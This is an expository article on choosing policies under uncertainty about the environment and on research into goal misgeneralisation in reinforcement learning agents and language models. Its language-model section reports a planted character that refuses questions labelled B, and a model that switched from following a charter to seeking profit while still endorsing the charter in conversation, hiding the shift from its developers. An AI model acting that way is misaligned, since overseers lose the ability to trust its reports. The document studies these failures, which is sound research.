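# Worst-case, chance-constrained and averaged safety across candidate environments

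## Choosing a policy when the environment is not known

Decision-making under environment uncertainty is the problem of choosing how an agent should act when several descriptions of its surroundings fit everything its designers know. It comes up in operations research, medicine, finance, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from numerical rewards. Engineers train such a system on recorded data or in a simulator, then deploy it elsewhere. Often the training data fit more than one account of how the new environment works or what the system should do there. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

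*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner earn almost the same reward in training. If the cheese is then placed elsewhere, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still navigate there competently, but it won't get the cheese.

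Designers can plan for the average over the candidate environments, for the worst of them, or for something in between. These approaches can lead to opposite behaviour on the same numbers, so they need exact definitions.

### Processes, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. For a delivery robot about to start work in a hospital, a state describes the robot's location, load and battery charge at one moment. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as driving on or slowing down. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward is the number that the designers assign to that step, positive for a delivered parcel and negative for a collision. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, adds a probability distribution over starting states and makes explicit the Markov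 assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A policy maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each action. A stationary policy uses only the current state. A history-dependent policy can use everything since the start, including the results of earlier actions. History doesn't help in a single, fully known process, because some stationary policy is already optimal, but it can help when the process is uncertain.

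The return of a policy π in an environment e is the total reward that it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π, e) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Suppose the designers do not know which process the robot will meet. They write down a family of processes that share states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and sometimes in their rewards. Each process is a candidate environment, a fully specified world that fits what the designers know, and all the processes together form the candidate set. Bordais and Raskin (2026) study finite families of this kind in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*. The agent sees its state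 at every step but not which environment it is in, and the environment does not change during the run.

The robot trained on level, empty floors, and its designers consider three candidate worlds. In world A, the hospital is much like the training site. World B has crowded corridors, which remove most of the benefit of speed. World C has a polished ramp, where a robot at full speed slides into people. The designers give these worlds probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

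One more quantity needs a definition. The regret of a policy in an environment is the best return that any policy could get there minus the return that this policy gets:

R(π, e) = max over π′ of J(π′, e) − J(π, e)

A policy with zero regret in an environment does as well there as any policy could, even if the outcome is bad.

### Chance inside a world, and doubt about which world

A policy's results can be unpredictable for two reasons, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) separate with a pair of experiments in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, they run one policy many times in a single process, and the returns vary because transitions and rewards involve chance. In the second, they draw several processes from a probability distribution, run the same policy many times in each, and average the returns within each process. The averages still differ from process to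 process, and that remaining spread comes from not knowing which process is the real one.

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance within a known environment, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the environment itself. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, illustrate both with a car. The same push on the accelerator never produces exactly the same speed twice, which is aleatoric uncertainty. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and a better measurement will reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent that must play an arcade game its designer has never seen. Uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, uncertainty about the shape of the next piece is aleatoric.

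Treating uncertainty about a fixed environment as randomness in each transition can give the wrong expected return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a process that gives a reward of 1 at every step until it stops. At each step it continues with probability X, where X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of one half, the expected return is 2 ln 2 (about 1.39) if X is drawn once and kept, but 4/3 (about 1.33) if X is redrawn at every step. The return is higher when X is fixed because a high X that persists produces long runs, which collect more reward. An agent can also learn about a fixed environment from its observations, which it cannot do if the environment is redrawn at every step.

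Designers express their doubt about the environment as a prior, the probabilities they give to the candidates before seeing data, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(e | data) is proportional to P(data | e) × P(e)

Data change these probabilities when the candidates assign the data different probabilities. Bordais and Raskin use a three-card deck in which either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. A player who is initially three-quarters sure that card 2 is the double, and then draws a card 2, should become six-sevenths sure. If two candidates assign the data the same probability, the ratio between the candidates' own probabilities does not change.

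Badings and colleagues repeat the common statement that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, which is true only for some data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that other data can leave it unchanged, using a simple example. Suppose a fair coin is flipped and the result is hidden. The label at input 0 is a fresh, independent coin flip, and the label at input 1 is the hidden result. All the training data come from input 0, and the task is to predict the label at input 1. No amount of this training data gives any information about that label, but a single observation at input 1 reveals it.

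Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the environment is known. Sample-reducible uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source, while mechanism-reducible uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source. The robot's uncertainty about ramps is mechanism-reducible. On level, empty floors, the robot would expect the same observations in worlds A, B and C, so another year of driving on those floors would leave the probabilities at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

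Statisticians have long known that, given the parameters the data can identify, the data add nothing to prior knowledge about the parameters they cannot identify (*The Bayesian Way*, 2025). A proof in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) applies the same reasoning in the limit of unlimited data. The posterior concentrates on the models that fit equally well, and among those models it stays proportional to the prior. Designers therefore have only their initial beliefs to distinguish between those models.

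This problem remains even when a small share of the training inputs is informative. Young also shows that the number of samples needed then grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one training run in a million includes a ramp, the designers learn almost nothing about ramps from ten thousand runs.

Engineers' standard check for ignorance, training several networks from different random starts and seeing whether they disagree, can also fail here. Young tried this with eight small networks on a noisy version of the hidden-coin problem. During training, the measure of disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 on the same scale. The networks agreed because they had all converged on the same hedged prediction, even though none of them could answer the question.

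*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the aleatoric–epistemic vocabulary and proposes a replacement. Choosing a policy requires only a narrower distinction between outcomes, which vary from step to step within a run, and the environment, which stays the same throughout the run.

### Five rules applied to the robot

The robot has three policies to choose from. Under Fast it drives at full speed, under Careful it drives slowly and keeps its distance, and under Idle it stays in the charging dock. Each number below is a return, so it is already an average over chance within that world.

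| Policy | World A (0.90) | World B (0.08) | World C (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 60 | −200 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rule for choosing a policy has to turn each row into a single score. In the formulas, p(e) is the probability of world e, and the tail fraction q is the share of probability, counted from the worst worlds, that a quantile or tail average uses. Each rule selects the policy with the highest score, except minimax regret, which selects the one with the lowest.

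| Rule | Score of policy π | Fast | Careful | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | sum over e of p(e) × J(π, e) | 90.8 | 77.2 | 0 | Fast |
| Worst case | min over e of J(π, e) | −200 | −20 | 0 | Idle |
| Minimax regret | max over e of R(π, e) | 200 | 20 | 100 | Careful |
| Quantile, q = 0.10 | Q(π, q) = largest y for which P(J(π, e) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − q | 100 | 80 | 0 | Fast |
| Quantile, q = 0.05 | as above | 60 | 70 | 0 | Careful |
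| Quantile, q = 0.01 | as above | −200 | −20 | 0 | Idle |
| CVaR, q = 0.10 | mean of Q(π, u) for u from 0 to q | 8 | 52 | 0 | Careful |

**Averaging.** Fast scores 90 + 4.8 − 4. An accident on the ramp loses 200 points, but its probability is 0.02, so it lowers the score by only 4. There is a good argument for accepting that risk. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that if the prior is right, a policy's return averaged over the posterior is exactly its expected return after deployment, so no other rule does better in expectation.

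The policy that does best on average across the candidate environments can also differ from the one that did best in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. Reading the map worked perfectly in every training zoo, while peeking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Peeking is the better policy if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps.

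The argument against averaging is that each hospital is only one of the candidate environments. A company with robots in a thousand independent hospitals will see results close to the average, but the patients at the bottom of the ramp are affected only by what the robot does in their own hospital. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, make the general point that the policy with the best average can carry a risk of intolerably poor performance, and that someone might reasonably accept a lower average to avoid it.

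**Worst case.** This rule, also called maximin, does not use the probabilities. It would keep the robot in its dock even if world C had one chance in a billion. Its defenders can reply that the probabilities may be invented. In the car example, Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for putting a probability distribution on a mass known only to lie in a range. Bordais and Raskin prove that, for objectives that each run either meets or fails, the best guaranteed value equals the best average value under the most pessimistic prior. Similarly, in the robot's table, if all the probability is on world C, averaging also chooses Idle, with a score of 0.

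**Minimax regret.** The best available returns are 100 in world A, 70 in B and 0 in C. The regrets in those worlds are therefore 0, 10 and 200 for Fast; 20, 0 and 20 for Careful; and 100, 70 and 0 for Idle. This rule is less conservative than the worst-case rule because staying in the dock incurs regret in the worlds where deliveries were possible.

The weakness is that a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) therefore defines regret relative to a menu of feasible acts. If the robot's menu also included a detour by the service lift that returns −20, 0 and 90, the best return in world C would rise from 0 to 90, and the largest regrets would become 290 for Fast, 110 for Careful, 100 for Idle and 120 for the detour. Adding the detour would change the selected policy from Careful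 to Idle, even though the detour itself is not selected.

The **quantile** rule, also called the percentile criterion, scores a policy by the highest return it reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − q. At q = 0.10, Fast scores 100 because world A alone has the required probability of 0.90. If one percentage point of probability moved from A to B, Fast would drop to 60 and Careful to 70, so the choice would switch to Careful. The score also doesn't depend on how bad returns get beyond the cut-off, so replacing −200 with −2,000,000 would change nothing at q = 0.10 or q = 0.05.

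**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average return over the worst fraction q of probability, so it does reflect how severe a disaster is. At q = 0.10 the tail consists of worlds B and C, and Fast scores (0.08 × 60 − 0.02 × 200) / 0.10 = 8. The choice again depends on q, but less abruptly than with the quantile. Idle scores highest when q is below about 0.026, Careful when q is between about 0.026 and 0.32, and Fast when q is above that range.

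Four of these rules are weighted averages of the quantiles of a policy's return, under a scheme by Chen and Bowling that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe. Weighting all quantiles equally gives the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the lowest quantile gives the worst case, putting it all on one chosen quantile gives the quantile rule, and weighting quantiles equally up to a cut-off gives CVaR. Benyamine and colleagues unify rules in a similar way by applying a risk measure to a policy's return, which they treat as varying randomly with the environment. Minimax regret fits neither scheme because it also depends on the returns of the other policies.

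Financial analysts and many reinforcement learning researchers apply CVaR and quantiles to the random variation in outcomes of a single known process. Benyamine and colleagues point out that this guards against bad luck, whereas the scores in the table guard against being in an environment where the policy does badly, so a policy can be safe in one sense and dangerous in the other.

### What the example leaves out

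The three policies don't learn from what happens as they act, although real policies can. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions, in which the action that leads to the good state in one world leads to the bad state in the other. The agent faces this choice every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best stationary policy chooses by coin flip each time and guarantees a return of about 2.37. A policy that flips a coin only for the first choice, then repeats or switches its action depending on which state it reached, guarantees about 4.29. An agent that knew the world from the start would get 4.74.

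The same thing can happen in the hospital. Suppose the robot could inspect the building, losing 4 points, and then use the best policy for the world it found. Its returns would be 96, 66 and −4. The average is 91.6, better than Fast, and the largest regret is only 4. The dock is still the best choice under the worst-case rule, and under the quantile rule and CVaR when q is below about 0.02, because the building may turn out to be world C. The table doesn't show whether such an inspection is possible or safe in practice.

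The example also puts deliveries and injuries on one scale. A hospital might prefer a chance constraint, which sets a separate limit on collisions and requires the robot to stay within it with a stated probability over the candidate worlds. If Fast exceeds the limit only in world C, it meets the limit with probability 0.98. That satisfies a requirement of 0.95 but not 0.99, however many parcels Fast delivers.

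The 0.02 probability for world C is a guess about a place the robot has never seen, and data from level floors cannot correct it. Averaging can tolerate some error in this figure. If probability moves from world A to world C, Fast stays ahead until C reaches 0.088, more than four times the original figure. That margin could still be too small, since the 0.02 was never measured.

The list of worlds is also a guess. Suppose the designers had not thought of ramps and had listed only A and B. Under the worst-case rule, they would then choose Careful, which guarantees 70, instead of Idle. Under minimax regret, they would choose Fast, whose largest regret would be 10. Neither rule needs probabilities, but the results of both depend heavily on which worlds are listed, and an unlisted world has no influence on any of the five rules.

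## Evidence that training leaves the goal undetermined

In the hospital example, the designers compared three finished policies and picked one. In machine learning, a training procedure usually selects the policy by searching for one that scores well on the training data. If several policies score equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere, the score does not determine which one the procedure returns. Experiments on image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models show that this happens, and they give some idea of what determines the result instead.

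### Equal scores, different behaviour

The usual reference for the term underspecification is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), although researchers had studied versions of the idea before. In the paper's sense, a training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training data that engineers set aside for testing.

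In the standard epidemic model, different parameters can produce the same early growth in cases but different peaks. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give growth of 0.3 a day, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% in the first case and about 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D they started the fitting with.

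A model can also fail after deployment because a feature that predicted the right answer in training no longer does. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous, so ink predicts cancer in the training photographs, and any classifier that makes full use of those photographs will rely on the ink. Retraining won't help, because every copy will have the same fault. To test for underspecification, which should make the copies differ, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only small details, usually the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random number generator). They checked that the copies did equally well on held-out data, then ran stress tests on behaviour that those data don't cover.

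Fifty separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs predicted almost nothing about its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier with far more pretraining data showed the same pattern.

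D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result with the language model BERT. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between the gap in ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. This correlation had little relationship to accuracy, so a model could do the task well without relying heavily on the stereotype.

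### The agent that runs past the coin

An agent that acts over many steps can make mistakes, as a classifier does when it misreads a pixelated photograph. It can also keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, like the mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

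Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Running to the right is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

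A low score alone would not show this, because an agent that dies on the way also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted two outcomes. If the agent died or got stuck in levels like those of training, that was a failure of capability. If it missed a moved coin but still reached the end of the level, that was goal misgeneralisation. They also proposed a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

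p_agent(τ) = sum over reward functions R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over fixed policies d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or fixed policy. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward while p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. Langosco and colleagues could compute both sums in a small grid maze, where a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.067 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The sums become intractable in large environments, so the CoinRun result rests on the counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who use minimax regret to address goal misgeneralisation, use a simpler check. They measure how well a policy does on the proxy goal, which they never use in training.

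An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the counts should also be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin.

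Levels with the coin elsewhere are distinguishing environments, in which an agent that pursues the proxy goal scores badly. Training on a few of them can be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks need more. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. Even 2% is far more than the one training run in a million that included a ramp.

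Each training level ends in a wall, so the proxy goal "go to the wall" would have earned the same reward as "run to the right". When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the network's critic, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the component that acts, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to those estimates. A single training run had produced two different proxy goals in one network.

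### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigates where this preference comes from by training more than 1,000 agents.

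The original set-up was partly unfair to the line because the software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines vanish about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek drew new objects in pure colours, used small mazes without dead ends, and trained 100 agents by the same procedure with different seeds. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so the researchers could easily tell which agents had kept their skills.

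Most of the agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most of the agents remained competent. Here the seed set both the network's initial weights and its training mazes, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

The explanation lies mainly in how computers store pictures. The agent receives red, green and blue as three separate images. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so the agent can find a yellow line in either the red image or the green one for the same reward. An agent that relies on the green image will still detect a green line but may miss a red one. In a later batch of 100 agents, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. The researchers had designed the experiment to test whether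 agents pursued colour or shape, but many agents had learned something else.

Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who trained even a hundred agents would probably not see such a case.

### Goals that outlast their training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and most then trained in a second stage with a different object. The main analysis used 108 agents, and adding agents trained with distracting objects brought the total to 298. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never pursued, with 100 runs per pair.

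Each agent's preferences were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.73% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the preferences from the training.

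For that, Brown and Young built a small model of how training creates preferences. Each object has a value φ · Sw, where φ lists its colour and shape, w holds ten numbers that training changes, and the matrix S describes how strongly the network responds to each feature and which features it confuses. In the simplest case, training on an object with features φ_g moves w until that object's value reaches a fixed level 1/τ:

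new w = w + [(1/τ − φ_g · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ_g‖²] × Sᵀφ_g

The formula accounts for two things that Brown and Young saw in the agents. First, training on a new goal mostly doesn't change the value of features that the goal lacks, so an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favored blue things and diamonds. Second, an agent learns less from a new goal that already has some value to it, because the term in square brackets is smaller. An agent that has learned to pursue red diamonds already gives some value to a red cross, so further training on red crosses teaches it little about the shape.

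This model predicted the preferred object with 87.71% accuracy, or 79.03% after setting aside how often the agents reached neither object. On the first measure, a version given only the last stage of training reached 77.28%, so earlier training matters, but a version given both stages without their order reached 87.10%. Order had a marked effect when the two goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the variation overall. The study used only one seed per agent, so it cannot show how much variation chance would add.

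### Language models

Comparable results for language models have appeared in 2025 and 2026, though some concern skills or harmful answers more than goals. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The model learned to speak as each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on those questions from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on identical questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had selected Alice, who refuses questions labelled B.

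In another version the labels were years. Training on 2025 questions corrected the answers for that year, and training on 2026 questions then did the same for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues planted all these behaviours themselves and present the results only as proof that such failures can exist.

Their mathematical analysis applies more widely. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the average reward r̄. For two policies i and j that both earn the highest available reward r*,

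rate of change of log(wᵢ / wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) × (r* − r̄)

As long as the mixture still contains a worse policy, r* − r̄ is positive, so whichever of the two policies starts ahead gets further ahead. Bayes' rule would leave the ratio unchanged in a tie like this, but reinforcement learning in this model increases it, even though the data don't favor either policy.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) specified the final behaviour less directly, in models of up to 110 billion parameters. The model plays a dispatcher who chooses a ship for a trade route, and it can either maximise profit or follow a charter of rules. Some models first read many documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others read about dispatchers who seek profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In test cases where the motives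 conflicted, the largest model's choices depended on its earlier reading. It chose by the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents, and by profit 92% of the time after the profit documents.

That influence was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The first model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so its developers could not have discovered the change by asking it. The same share of distinguishing levels had the opposite effect in CoinRun, where it steered the agent towards the intended goal.

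The training method also mattered. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task without written reasoning left every version leaning slightly towards profit, whichever documents it had been given.

Random seeds also affect language models. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then taught each model a new geometric task using cities either all in the Americas or all outside them. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on questions that mixed the two groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five identical fine-tuning runs of a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave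 harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82, partly because of randomness in generating the answers.

The random seed may affect larger models less. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word-by-word predictions of larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of small models never did. But similar predictions do not guarantee similar generalisation. When Yang and Park trained weak models to copy a strong model's predictions more closely, they still failed on the mixed questions. The weak models improved only when they copied the strong model's internal representation of the cities.

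These studies show that several goals can fit the same training data, and that which one a network learns can depend on which features it picks up most easily, on earlier training and on chance. They do not show how often frontier systems, the leading developers' most capable models, learn the wrong goal. Nearly all of the researchers made the goal ambiguous on purpose, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times, and Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may not match what companies do in private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates the problem with the coin agent.

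Langosco and colleagues give a reason to expect the problem outside the laboratory. Goal misgeneralisation requires both training varied enough to produce real skills and a proxy that stops tracking the intended goal after deployment, and they think almost every complex task meets both conditions. They say these conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Whether goal misgeneralisation occurs also depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

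### Does a predictable bias narrow the candidate set?

If designers could predict that bias, they would not have to treat every goal that fits the data as equally likely. Brown and Young's results are the best evidence that designers can sometimes predict it. Their model has only 57 parameters for 298 agents, and its error hardly rose on training histories it had not seen. It also predicted far better than chance for agents with two stages of training when it was fitted only to agents with one.

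But the biases found in one set-up may not predict those in another. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, while in the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, the agent followed colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of that preference to the separate colour images. Nobody has a comparable table of features for a frontier model.

Even a reliable prediction only changes the probabilities of the candidates, without ruling any out. That helps with averaging, quantiles and CVaR, but it doesn't help with the worst-case rule unless designers exclude unlikely goals. They might then exclude a goal that an agent actually learns, such as the preference for the white gem that one agent in 512 developed.

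Knowing what a system has learned is also different from knowing what it should do. Even if a designer can predict that the agent will run to the right, the training data still fit both "get the coin" and "reach the end", so the agent has no more reason to prefer the coin. The prediction is most useful before training ends, when the designer can use it to choose which environments to add to distinguish the two goals.

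## Averaging over candidate environments

Designers usually train one policy on all their chosen environments to maximise its average return. Robotics engineers do this with domain randomisation, which samples the training environments from a fixed distribution.

### Domain randomisation

Engineers start with a simulator whose physical settings they can change, such as the friction of the floor, the weight of the load or the noise in the sensors. They calibrate it against the real machine and choose a range for each setting. Training then repeats three steps:

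1. Draw a value for every setting, and keep those values for one episode, which is a single run of the task.
2. Let the current policy act in many such episodes, and record what happens.
3. Pool the episodes and adjust the policy in the direction that raises their average return.

The engineers then install the policy in the real machine without further training. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, add that the policy often has a memory, so it can use its first steps to identify what kind of environment it is in. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, make explicit that the procedure applies the averaging rule with the sampling distribution as the prior. The engineers may have picked that distribution for convenience, but they will get the policy that suits someone who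 believes it gives the real probabilities. Suppose they simulated worlds A, B and C equally often to give the hospital robot plenty of practice in each. Fast would average −13, Careful 43 and Idle 0, so training would favour Careful, even though Fast does best under the designers' own probabilities.

Sampling evenly over a range doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on which quantity the engineers sample. A robot's stopping distance is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient of the floor. If that coefficient lies between 0.1 and 1, sampling friction evenly puts 11% of episodes on floors with a coefficient below 0.2, while sampling stopping distance evenly puts 56% of episodes there.

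*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) states that the chance of drawing a model close to reality shrinks exponentially as the number of settings grows. For example, if each of ten settings must fall within the right tenth of its range, only one episode in ten billion will qualify.

A short proof by Chen and colleagues shows how the guarantee depends on the sampling distribution. Maximising average return is the same as minimising average regret, because the best attainable return in each environment doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose that some policy has a regret of at most C in every candidate. Its average regret is then at most C, so the policy with the lowest average regret also averages at most C. Regret is never negative, so one environment's share of that average, p(e) × R(π, e), cannot exceed C either. Therefore

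R(π, e) ≤ C / p(e)

In the hospital, Careful's regret is at most 20 in every world. The policy that averaging selects could therefore have a regret of up to about 22 in world A, but up to 1,000 in world C. Fast's regret in world C is 200.

Engineers can also fit the sampling distribution to data from the real system. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that chooses the bell-shaped distribution over settings that makes the recorded transitions most probable. They prove that, with enough data, this distribution narrows onto the true settings. The proof assumes that no other distribution would produce the same transitions in the recorded situations. Data from level floors don't meet that condition for ramps, so the fitted distribution could leave out slippery ramps.

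### How a visible task becomes partly hidden

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues use one, which they call the epistemic POMDP, to describe what a policy faces after deployment. Training on a finite set of environments leaves a posterior over the candidates, and each episode begins by drawing one environment e from it. The full state is the pair (e, s), but the agent observes only s, and e stays the same until the episode ends. A task can therefore be fully observable in every candidate environment and still be partially observable to an agent that doesn't know which candidate it is in.

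Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a small photograph of a piece of clothing and must name its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends after a correct guess or 20 attempts. In any one candidate environment, the photograph determines the answer, so the best policy is deterministic and names the right category on the first guess.

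When a standard agent trained on 10,000 photographs guessed wrongly on a new one, it repeated that guess until time ran out. Two other agents did as well in training but better on new photographs. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most to least likely.

Suppose training leaves the agent 64% sure that a photograph shows a shirt and 36% sure that it shows a coat. An agent that always says "shirt" makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent that says "shirt" first and switches to "coat" if that is wrong makes 0.36 on average.

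An agent without memory cannot rule out a category that it has already tried, so it does best by randomising. Let pᵢ be the posterior probability of category i, and let πᵢ be the probability of guessing i at each attempt. Ignoring the time limit, the expected number of wrong guesses is

sum over i of pᵢ × (1/πᵢ − 1)

This is smallest when pᵢ/πᵢ² is the same for every category, which makes πᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ. The agent should therefore say "shirt" four times in seven and "coat" three times in seven, which gives 0.96 wrong guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to its beliefs would give an average of 1, the same as flipping a coin.

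The policy that is best on average can also be suboptimal in every candidate environment. In another example by Ghosh and colleagues, two worlds are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first world and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and a third always earns 0. Without memory, the best policy on average is always to take the third action. Because that action is not the best in either world, a method that only combines the best policies for each world will never find it.

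An agent that remembers its rewards can do better. If it tries the first action once, it loses 0.5 on average but learns which world it is in, and it can then earn 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its average return is 8.5.

Adding randomness at every decision, as some training methods do, is a poor substitute for hedging. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching maze whose goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. In a maze with ten forks in a row, the best policy without memory flips a coin at the first fork and then keeps to that side, so it succeeds half the time. If it also took the wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it would succeed only 19% of the time. A policy that turned at random at every fork would succeed once in 1,024 attempts.

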